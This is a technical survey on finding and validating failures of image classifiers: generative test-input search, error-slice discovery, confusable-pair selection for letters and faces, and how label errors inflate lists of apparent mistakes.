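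The test set has no errors for the last three pairs, so it can't show which is the riskiest, but their escape rates differ clearly. A rate of 92% means that the search can usually reshape a 4 until the classifier labels it a 7. Some of those images may really have become 7s, so an escape rate is not a failure rate.

To check that a high escape rate can reveal a fault in the classifier, Kang and colleagues mixed the training labels of digit pairs that it rarely confused, such as 0 and 1, and retrained it. When at most 10% of the labels were mixed, the share mixed had a correlation of 0.877 with the rise in the escape rate, compared with 0.525 for the test error rate. On small colour photographs, the correlations were 0.829 and 0.454. Once the share reached 20%, the two measures tracked it about equally well.

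### Generators that follow a text prompt

A VAE trained on the classifier's own training data has the same gaps as that data. Kang and colleagues note that if a face dataset has few people of some ethnicity, the VAE will rarely generate such faces, so the search is poorly suited to finding failures on them. A text-to-image model can get around this because it was trained on a much broader set of images and a tester can prompt it for what is missing.

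In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, in a genetic search similar to SINVAD's. A prompt specified the kind of picture and the intended class, and the classifier had to assign the first image to that class. The search then altered the model's latent vector to shrink the gap between the classifier's confidence in the intended class and in the next most likely class, until the classifier chose the other class.

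A group of 364 crowd workers checked the failures, with two people for each image. Each person chose the class the image showed or marked it as outside the task, for example because it showed no handwritten digit. The table gives the results for the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Task | Failures found | Valid according to both raters | Valid and still the intended class | Share of all failures |
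|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Counting every failure as usable would have overstated the number of usable failures on house numbers more than twentyfold. Smaller steps helped there, with 15 usable failures out of 66, but made little difference on handwritten digits (MNIST). Part of the drift may come from a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt, which the researchers kept lower during the search than for the first image. An older type of generator, a generative adversarial network that takes the class as an input, did better than the newest type on MNIST, with 42 usable failures out of 96.

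Diffusion models are also slow. Stable Diffusion took about two seconds per ImageNet image, so a search that ran the maximum 250 rounds of 25 images each would take over three hours. The pizza searches needed only about 13 rounds on average, or roughly ten minutes.

These prompts specified only the class. To test a rare subgroup, a tester would add its defining attribute to the prompt, for example "a landbird over water". Raters would then have to confirm that both the bird and the background were correct.

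Invalid images are likely to be a bigger problem for better classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human study by Riccio and Tonella, who found that failures generated for a high-quality system were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one. Presumably a good classifier fails on fewer realistic images, so a search has to move further away from them to find a failure. Some testers judge a set of test inputs by its coverage, such as the share of the network's neurons that it activates. According to *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), the coverage measures then in use could not distinguish valid images from invalid ones, so a tester who aims for high coverage may collect more invalid images.

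### What counts as an error slice

Some methods both generate failing inputs and group them. In *Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues searched the latent space of a VAE for digits and traffic signs that a classifier gets wrong, then clustered them. Their search found up to 75 times as many failures as random sampling of the latent space. Each cluster marks a region that may contain a defect, and a person still has to examine that region.

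Most work on grouping starts from real images. It looks for error slices, groups of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the classifier fails far more often than elsewhere. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, define one by comparing inputs of the same class with and without an attribute:

e(class y, with the attribute) ≫ e(class y, without the attribute),

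where e is the error rate. Suppose a bird classifier meets 1,000 photographs of waterbirds. It misclassifies 45 of the 900 taken over water (5%) and 40 of the 100 taken over land (40%). Its accuracy on waterbirds is 91.5%, which hides the fact that it fails on two in five of those photographed over land. The sign ≫ leaves open how large a gap must be. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues required a difference in accuracy of at least 10%.

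Such a group is easy to find if somebody has recorded the background of every photograph. Usually nobody has, so slice discovery methods are designed to work without those records.

### Embed, cluster, describe

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, set the pattern for much of this work. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, turns every image into a list of numbers. It places images and texts with similar content close together.
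2. **Cluster.** An algorithm fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the embeddings, taking into account each image's recorded label and the classifier's answer.
3. **Describe.** For each cluster, Domino finds the phrases whose embeddings lie closest to it, such as "a bird on grass".

In the clustering step, as Liu and colleagues write it, an image with embedding u, recorded label y and answer ŷ fits cluster S to the degree

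P(S) · P(u | S) · [P(y | S) · P(ŷ | S)]^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much errors count relative to appearance. At γ = 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone. Suppose 90% of a cluster's images have the label "waterbird" and the classifier calls 80% of the cluster "landbird". The bracket is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a waterbird that the classifier gets wrong and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for one it gets right. At γ = 1, the mistake therefore fits the cluster four times as well. At γ = 10, the value Liu and colleagues used, it fits about a million (4¹⁰) times as well, so the mistakes group together unless they look very different.

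Researchers usually score these methods by Precision@10. For each known flaw, they take the discovered slice that matches it best and count how many of the slice's ten most typical images belong to the flawed group.

### Chest X-rays with planted flaws

Liu and colleagues extended Domino from images to the other information that hospitals keep. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and metadata such as the angle of view. They trained classifiers with one of three flaws built in:

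- a false association between the absence of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the presence of medical devices;
- a shortage of side views among the training images of enlarged hearts;
- wrong labels on 30% of the frontal images that showed an abnormality.

For each flaw they repeated the experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, a fifth of which came from the flawed group. The method could return up to five slices per run, and they reported the one with the highest Precision@10. As a baseline, they measured what share of all misclassified images had the attribute behind the flaw. The last column below shows the calculated result of drawing ten misclassified images at random five times and keeping the best draw.

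| Planted flaw | Baseline | Images only | Images, reports and metadata | Best combination | Best of five random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False association | 0.472 | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.638 | about 0.65 |
| Rare side views | 0.301 | 0.621 | 0.742 | 0.909 | about 0.47 |
| Wrong labels | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.744 | about 0.84 |

Only the scores for side views were clearly better than the best of five random draws. They reached 0.909 with metadata alone, which is unsurprising because the metadata include the angle of view. Adding more kinds of information did not consistently help, and it made the score worse when the labels were wrong.

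The descriptions give better support for the method. To describe a slice, Liu and colleagues looked for words more common in the records of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the false association, these words consistently related to devices, such as "tube" and "line". For wrong labels, the word "portable" came up repeatedly, which is relevant to the frontal view because portable machines take frontal X-rays.

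### Clustering by named concepts

A separate model's description of a cluster may be unrelated to why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by analysing concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts ("medium size", "lake background") and then compute the class from those predictions alone. Researchers can change one concept and see how the model's output changes. CB-SLICE uses such changes to select the concepts that most affect the output on misclassified images, clusters those images by how strongly the model predicted each concept, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

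The evaluation used four datasets with two known flaws each. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the bird, so models fail on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. The table gives Precision@10, averaged over five runs, for models that learned concepts and classes together.

| Dataset | k-means (appearance only) | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
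| CelebA (faces) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The gap between CB-SLICE and Domino is wider when every image in a slice counts. On Waterbirds, the flawed group made up 76% of the best-matching slice for CB-SLICE and 24% for Domino. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE does well because it clusters only the misclassified images. This also gives it an advantage from the start, since a flawed group makes up a larger share of the mistakes than of the whole dataset.

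A bigger advantage is that the list of concepts already included the feature the method had to find. For Waterbirds, it included the background. For MNIST-Sum, where the researchers had coloured most pairs of 1s red, they added "red" to the list. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which concept to include, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when concepts are missing. An organisation with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model to use the method, and the slices would describe that model's failures rather than the original classifier's.

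CB-SLICE also produced slices that matched no planted flaw. In one, the model misread a right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it mistook landbirds for waterbirds, apparently because it wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that belongs to a waterbird about 94% of the time in this dataset. It classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the failures. These slices are more informative than the planted flaws, but Konforti and colleagues could judge them only by inspection.

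### Detectors and a benchmark made by experts

An object detector can find nineteen people in a photograph and miss the twentieth, and marking the whole image as a failure would obscure the cause. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates each object separately. A language model first lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others from captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

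To test it, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark from over 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three senior researchers studied the mistakes and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices. Unlike the flaws in the X-ray experiments, these came from the models' own mistakes.

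On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS, which clusters embeddings. It scored 0.805 on the segmentation slices, for which Zhang and colleagues report no competing method. Most of the useful conditions came from the language model's general knowledge. Conditions from that source alone scored 0.62, while conditions drawn from the data scored 0.21. GH-ESD may therefore be better at confirming difficulties that people expect than at finding surprising ones.

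GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices than HiBug2, 102 compared with 3,666 combinations. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched one the experts had defined, and that they covered 90% of the experts' slices. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. The same model had proposed GH-ESD's conditions, so it may have favoured GH-ESD's wording.

### Are the slices real?

A search through thousands of groups will find some with high error rates even if the classifier's errors are random. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images regardless of what they show, and a tester examines groups of 20. Any one group has a 4.3% chance of containing five or more errors, an error rate of at least 25%. Among 3,666 groups, about 160 would reach that rate by chance, and each would have a plausible description.

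The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the groups by how unlikely their error rates would be by chance, and compares the probability for the k-th most unlikely of m groups with a limit of 5% × k/m. For a single real slice to pass among 3,666 groups, the probability of its error rate arising by chance must be below about 0.0014%, which for a group of 20 would take ten errors. Among 102 groups, eight errors would be enough, so testing a short list of sensible conditions makes real slices easier to confirm.

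Zhang and colleagues applied this correction to a version of their test that uses rank correlation, and its results held up. Their benchmark made this almost certain, because they had replaced the models' predictions with the correct answer for every object outside the experts' slices. A group that doesn't overlap one of those slices therefore contains no errors and can't look bad by chance. In a real audit, the ordinary scattered mistakes would still be there.

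Researchers can score a method on flaws they already know about, but a high score shows only that the method can recover the kind of flaw they chose. Scores also vary with the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues, who used different models and resampled the validation images so that the false association was still present, report between 0.53 and 0.72.

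Another possible test is to train the classifier on a slice, which should help if the slice is real. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector with extra weight on photographs of bicycles partly hidden by people, a slice that GH-ESD had found. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle photographs. But the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the slice.

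A more direct test is to measure the error rate on new images that fit the slice's description. If a group had five errors in 20 by luck, its error rate will fall towards the classifier's usual 10%, while the rate for a real slice will stay high. To test the misread 3s in MNIST-Sum, one would collect or generate more right-hand 3s of the same shape, have people confirm that they are 3s, and count how many the model classifies as 2.

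## How are the most confusable pairs chosen, and what does the chooser miss?

Many of a classifier's failures involve two things it can't tell apart, such as two letters or two people's faces. Searching for such pairs is harder than searching for single inputs because there are many more pairs. A collection of n inputs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 photographs make 49,995,000. A person who spent ten seconds looking at each pair would need about 70 working years.

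Testers therefore use a model, called the selector, to choose the pairs. The selector turns each photograph into an embedding, which takes only 10,000 runs, and a program then compares the embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. People look only at the highest-scoring pairs, so they never see a pair that the selector scores as dissimilar.

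Two selectors can rank the same pairs in opposite order. The linear classifier doesn't distinguish (1, 1) from (5, −2), since f is 2 at both, but f is 3 at (1.2, 1.1). A selector that compares values of f would therefore match (1, 1) with (5, −2). A selector that uses straight-line distance would match (1, 1) with (1.2, 1.1), which is 0.22 away.

### Counting confusions between classes

With a small number of classes, testers can rank pairs of classes from the errors on labelled data. They tabulate the answers in a confusion matrix, with a row for each recorded class and a column for each answer. Here is an invented one for animal photographs:

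| Recorded class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "fox" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 940 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Dog | 40 | 955 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Fox | 1 | 9 | 40 | 50 |

Cats and dogs have the most errors between them, 90, but the data hold twenty times as many cats or dogs as foxes. The symmetric confusion rate allows for this by averaging the error rates in the two directions:

r(i, j) = ½ · (Mᵢⱼ/Nᵢ + Mⱼᵢ/Nⱼ).

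The confusion rate for classes i and j is ½ × (Mᵢⱼ/Nᵢ + Mⱼᵢ/Nⱼ), where Mᵢⱼ is the number of inputs of class i that the classifier puts in class j, and Nᵢ is the number of inputs of class i. The rate is ½ × (0.05 + 0.04) = 0.045 for cats and dogs and ½ × (0.005 + 0.18) = 0.0925 for dogs and foxes, so dogs and foxes move to the top.

Rates computed from very few inputs are unreliable. If the data also included four wolves, misclassifying just one as a dog would make the rate for wolves and dogs 0.125, the highest in the matrix. Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, ranked pairs of letters by this rate and excluded any pair with fewer than five errors.

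Nouri trained a network on 106,080 images of handwritten letters and computed the rates on 6,240 others, 240 for each letter. Eight of the 325 possible pairs made the final list. Because every letter had the same number of images, the rate gave the same order as the raw error counts, and the five-error rule could not have changed the top eight. That rule matters for uneven data like the animal photographs. Nouri then trained a second network for longer, on slightly more data, and tested it on 20,800 new images. The table compares the second network's errors with the number expected if the first network's rates had held.

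| Pair | Errors in the search | Expected on the test set | Found on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and L | 104 | 347 | 344 |
| G and Q | 38 | 127 | 137 |
| U and V | 9 | 30 | 49 |
| R and V | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| D and O | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| C and E | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| I and J | 7 | 23 | 25 |
| H and N | 6 | 20 | 21 |

The two largest confusions were almost unchanged, but the order of the other six changed a lot. Small counts probably explain some of that, and the longer training may explain the rest. The eight pairs the search found still accounted for 614 of the second network's 908 errors.

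The confusions were hard to fix even after they were found. A third network, trained with an extra penalty for keeping these eight pairs too close together, made 605 errors on them instead of 614, and its overall accuracy was not reliably better. Some of the errors on I and L may be impossible to remove, since people can write either letter as a single vertical stroke.

### Ranking class pairs by the change an attack needs

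A confusion matrix can't rank pairs of classes with no errors between them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked such pairs by how much of an image an attack must change to turn one class into the other.

Their attack takes an image of a digit and a target class. It computes how each pixel affects each class's score, picks the two pixels that together best raise the target's score and lower the other classes' scores, and sets both to full brightness. It repeats this until the classifier outputs the target or the attack reaches its pixel limit. On 10,000 MNIST test images with nine targets each, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels. Successful attacks changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

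To get one number per pair, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack with nine allowances, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For each allowance k they recorded the success rate τₖ and the average distortion εₖ, the percentage of pixels changed. The hardness of getting from class s to class t is then

H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ)/2.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 20%, 60% and 100% of the images of one pair under three allowances, with average distortions of 1, 3 and 5. The hardness is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4. For a second pair with success rates of 10%, 30% and 90% and distortions of 1, 4 and 8, the hardness is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.1, so the second pair is harder to confuse.

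The formula is misleading when the attack mostly fails. With the same distortions of 1, 4 and 8 but success rates of only 5%, 10% and 15%, the hardness is about 0.43. That is the lowest of the three, although this pair resists the attack best. This probably mattered little on MNIST, where nearly every attack eventually succeeded. A tester who uses the formula on a more robust classifier should also check the success rates.

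Papernot and colleagues found that 1, 7 and 9 were easy digits to start from, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is probably partly because the attack can only add ink. It can add strokes to make a 1 look like an 8, but it can't erase parts of an 8 to make a 1.

Another search can therefore rank the same classes differently. The SINVAD search, which reshapes whole digits, turned a 1 into a 0 in only 172 of 1,000 attempts, although this should be fairly easy according to Papernot's results. The comparison is loose because the two groups attacked different networks.

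### Choosing pairs to train on

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each face into an embedding of 128 numbers with length 1, and declared a match when the squared distance between two embeddings fell below a threshold. They trained it on triplets. Each has an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person again) and a negative (somebody else), and its loss is

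max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α).

Here d is the squared distance and α, set to 0.2, is how much further away the negative has to be. Suppose the positive is 0.5 from the anchor:

| Distance to the negative | Loss | Kind of negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | hard (closer than the positive) |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | semi-hard (further than the positive, by less than α) |
| 0.9 | 0 | easy |

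The network learns nothing from easy triplets, so the choice of triplets matters. Schroff and colleagues had at least 100 million photographs, which make about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Because there were so many, they searched only within each training batch, usually around 1,800 photographs or 1.6 million pairs. They also avoided searching the full set because mislabelled and badly taken photographs would dominate the hardest pairs.

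Even within a batch, always taking the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, giving every photograph the same embedding. In a collapsed network all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly 0.2. A hard negative is closer than the positive, so its triplet has a loss above 0.2, and collapsing reduces it. A semi-hard triplet has a loss below 0.2, and collapsing would increase it. Schroff and colleagues used semi-hard negatives to reduce the risk of collapse.

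Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, object that the hardest negatives are precisely the cases where the model's distances do not reflect what the images show. They propose a small change to the loss that makes it feasible to train on them. *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019) instead changes the choice of positive, pairing each anchor with a similar image of its own class, which leaves the classes less tightly clustered.

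Training on the hardest cases doesn't always cause collapse, though. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* that Hermans, Beyer and Leibe avoided it with batches of only 72, and got better results than with other strategies. Their method, batch-hard selection, takes the most distant positive and the closest negative in the batch for each anchor.

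Batch size could account for much of the difference, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a negative very close to the anchor. Suppose a random negative has a 1% chance of being closer to the anchor than the positive is. The chance that at least one negative is closer is about 50% among 68 negatives and practically 100% among 1,760, so nearly every triplet in a large batch would have a loss above 0.2.

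Xu and colleagues offer a more general theory, proving that minimising the loss on the hardest triplets is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to bringing the network close to one that separates all the classes. But they set α to zero and assume that the embeddings stay spread out in every direction. The assumption about spread is needed to rule out collapse, because a collapsed network has the lowest possible loss, zero, when α is zero.

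The size of the pool matters to testers in the same way. The same model will look worse on the hardest 1,000 pairs out of 100 million than on the hardest 1,000 out of one million.

### Choosing pairs for a face-verification test

By 2024 the best face matchers scored over 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 pairs, which leaves about 12 errors to study. Wu, Tian and colleagues built two tests meant to be neither too easy nor too hard, described in *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024). Hadrian focuses on facial hair and Eclipse on lighting. Both use photographs from MORPH, which were taken under controlled conditions, because tests made from web photographs include people who are also in the training sets. Wu and colleagues found 47% of the people in LFW in one popular training set.

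They made Eclipse as follows:

1. In each of four demographic groups (African-American and Caucasian men and women), they kept the photographs with the brightest and the darkest faces.
2. They paired a bright and a dark photograph of the same person (a genuine pair), and two bright or two dark photographs of different people (an impostor pair).
3. A face matcher scored the similarity of every pair. They dropped genuine pairs below 0.3 and impostor pairs above 0.7, which were likely to be labelling errors.
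4. They dropped genuine pairs taken more than five years apart, and allowed each photograph in at most three genuine and three impostor pairs.
5. They took the 1,000 hardest genuine and 1,000 hardest impostor pairs in each group and removed the remaining bad ones by eye.

The final set has 750 genuine and 750 impostor pairs from each group. Ranking each group separately matters because a matcher may give strangers in one group higher similarity scores than strangers in another, and a single ranking could then fill up with pairs from the higher-scoring group.

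Wu and colleagues tested fifteen matchers, combining five training methods with three training sets. The matchers averaged 92.4% on Hadrian and 82.5% on Eclipse, compared with 94.0% on CPLFW, the hardest of the five older tests in the study. Every matcher scored at least 99.78% on random MORPH pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that hair and lighting cause the difficulty. This doesn't quite follow for Eclipse, because a matcher also picked its pairs for being hard, so they differ from the random pairs in both lighting and selection. A fairer comparison would have used the hardest pairs under ordinary lighting.

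### The same few photographs, again and again

A common problem with ranked pairs is that an unusual photograph, such as a blurred one, may lie close to hundreds of others in the embedding and take hundreds of places on the list. In step 4, Wu and colleagues limited how often each photograph could appear so that no single one would have an outsized effect on the results.

Earlier tests did not limit how many pairs a photograph could appear in. One photograph appears in 12 pairs in LFW, one in 28 pairs in AgeDB-30 (a test of age differences), and one in 82 pairs in DoppelVer (a test of look-alikes). In a test of 6,000 pairs, a photograph that appeared 82 times could change a matcher's score by 1.4 points. With the limit of six pairs, a photograph can change the score by at most 0.1 points.

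### A test made with one matcher favours some matchers

The matcher that scored the pairs for Hadrian and Eclipse was a network trained with the ArcFace method on Glint360K, a large set of web photographs. The table shows the average scores of the fifteen tested matchers by training set.

| Training set | CPLFW | Hadrian | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS1MV2 | 93.1% | 91.7% | 81.9% |
| WebFace4M | 94.3% | 90.7% | 82.2% |
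| Glint360K (the selector's) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |

Wu and colleagues drew Hadrian's candidate pairs at random and used the matcher only to drop suspect ones, but for Eclipse they kept the pairs that were hardest for the matcher. The ArcFace network trained on Glint360K, a close relative of the matcher, still had the best score of all fifteen networks on both Hadrian and Eclipse (95.65% and 83.95%), although one might expect the matcher's closest relatives to do worst on Eclipse.

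A likely reason is step 3, which Wu and colleagues also applied to Hadrian. Dropping genuine pairs below 0.3 and impostor pairs above 0.7 removes labelling errors, but it also removes the selector's own worst mistakes while keeping those of the other matchers. Glint360K may instead be better training data or have more bearded men, but general quality can't be the whole explanation, because its lead over WebFace4M is 4.0 points on Hadrian and only 0.4 on CPLFW. Anyone comparing vendors on such a test should ask which model chose or filtered the pairs.

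### Pairs that one model confuses and another separates

A second model can take the place of labels in identifying pairs of images that differ. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP embeds almost identically although they look clearly different. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text.

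They inspected the pairs, chose 150, and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers then asked the same questions of multimodal language models, which answer questions about images and often use CLIP to process them. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models they tried in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher. Those models are long out of date, but the way the test treats different image encoders is still instructive.

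In a related test, the researchers had ten CLIP-type models match images to short descriptions. The model that had selected the pairs scored 19.3%, the lowest of the ten, and the best scored 39.3%. The researchers conclude that larger models and more data helped with only two of nine kinds of visual detail. The other models' low scores support this, since nobody had chosen the pairs to make those models fail. The gap between them and the selecting model is less informative, because that model was bound to do badly on pairs chosen for its own failure to tell them apart.

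Using DINOv2 to choose the pairs also biases the test in its favor. Replacing three-quarters of the CLIP input to LLaVA, an open multimodal model, with input from DINOv2 raised its score on CLIP-blind pairs from 5.5% to 18.7%, although the model became worse at following instructions. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because DINOv2 separates every pair in the test. Another way of combining the two encoders raised LLaVA's score on the pairs from 5.5% to 16.7%, but only from 50.0 to 51.0 on POPE, a test built without DINOv2 that measures whether models report objects that aren't there.

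The search can't find differences that both models miss. If CLIP and DINOv2 both give two images a similarity of 0.97, the pair fails the second condition, however obvious the difference is to a person. Comparing two classifiers likewise misses the mistakes they share. Swapping the thresholds would find differences that DINOv2 misses and CLIP detects, and adding a third model would find some that both miss. Differences that every available model misses can turn up only if people also look at pairs drawn at random or chosen for another reason, such as photographs of twins.

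## How much of a list of hardest inputs is label error?

Some inputs top a list ranked by loss only because their labels are wrong. The number of such inputs depends on how accurate the classifier and the labels are.

Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 inputs are wrong, and the classifier has a true error rate of 2%. It gets about 198 of the 9,900 correctly labelled inputs wrong. It also gives the true class for about 98 of the 100 mislabelled inputs, and these correct answers count as errors too. About a third of the 296 apparent errors are therefore spurious. A better classifier, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has about 50 real errors and 100 spurious ones, so two-thirds of its apparent errors are due to bad labels.

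| True error rate | Real errors | Spurious errors | Spurious share of all errors | Spurious share of confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 16% | 63% |
| 2% | 198 | 98 | 33% | 82% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% | 99% |

If a share n of the labels is wrong and the true error rate is e, the spurious share of all errors is

n(1 − e) / [n(1 − e) + (1 − n)e],

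which is one half when e = n. A classifier that is more accurate than its labels will therefore have a list of errors made up mostly of bad labels.

Ranking errors by confidence increases the share that are label errors. The last column assumes that the classifier is at least 99% confident in 90% of its correct answers but in only 10% of its wrong ones, and that the tester looks only at errors with that much confidence. At a true error rate of 2%, about 88 spurious errors and 20 real ones remain. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for adjusting how much each example counts in training, and defines a "hard" example as one where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded label. It reports that the learned weights are also good at identifying mislabelled examples, as one would expect from the table.

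The arithmetic assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. In practice, both tend to make mistakes on difficult inputs, and a classifier can learn an annotator's habits from its training labels. If it repeats the annotator's mistake on 40 of the 100 mislabelled inputs, at most 60 spurious errors appear on the list. The other 40 are real errors that the test counts as correct, so ranking by loss will not reveal them.

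### How many labels are wrong in well-known test sets?

One standard way to search for wrong labels is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). It estimates how often annotators record each class when the true class is another:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts so that every input gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
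2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the inputs recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each input, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable. If it differs from the recorded class, the label is suspect.
4. Count the suspects for each pair of classes.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". A photograph labeled "cat" is suspect if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.75. A photograph labeled "dog" that gets 0.75 for "cat" is not suspect, even though the classifier disagrees with the label, because the classifier is usually more confident than that about cats.

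In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues then applied the method to ten popular test sets and had people check the inputs it flagged. They estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. This is a lower bound because people did not check the other inputs. If label errors and classifier errors were independent, then by the formula above, bad labels would make up more than half of the apparent errors of any classifier with a true error rate below 3.3%.

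Removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change how the benchmarks ranked models. This is plausible because the same bad labels lower every model's score by a similar amount. Wrong labels can still distort a list of one model's failures, because the list doesn't compare models.

### Reviewing every mistake of a strong model

For ImageNet, we can compare the arithmetic with a full review. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake that a network with three billion parameters made on part of the validation set. Experts had already recorded several acceptable classes for many of these images, so both "desk" and "monitor" could be correct for a photograph of a desk with a monitor. The network still made 676 apparent mistakes, which gave it an accuracy of 96.3%.

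Five of the researchers judged the network's mistakes in two rounds. They began with the 221 cases in which no earlier model had given the same answer. Each researcher judged every case, the group discussed disagreements, and the majority decided. They accepted the network's answer, or rejected the recorded label, in 140 of these cases. They then reviewed all the remaining mistakes, including those that an earlier panel had confirmed. In total, 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes were correct, unclear or the fault of the label, and 378 were real mistakes. This raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%.

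The network matched ImageNet's original single labels 89.5% of the time. If that rate holds for the roughly 18,000 reviewed images, it disagreed with the original label about 1,900 times. Only a fifth of those disagreements were real mistakes, so four-fifths were spurious. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an estimate by Northcutt's group that 5.83% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. With that figure and a true error rate of 2.1%, the formula gives a similar share, about 74%. The remaining spurious disagreements probably come from images with several acceptable classes.

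The panel sorted the 378 real mistakes into four categories:

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | a wall clock taken for a sundial |
| Choosing the nearest class for something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 14.3% | a chinchilla taken for a hamster |
| Relying on the surroundings (spurious correlation) | 13.8% | "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
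| Failing on an unusual member of a class | 7.9% | a stove taken for a hamper |

They also judged 155 of the mistakes, about 41%, to be "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. These major mistakes made up roughly 8% of the approximately 1,900 disagreements that the search began with.

The panel found similar results when it reviewed 198 new answers from a second, more accurate model: 92 were correct or were for images with problematic labels. The same was true of 47 of 100 mistakes that the first network made on a newer set of images collected in the same way.

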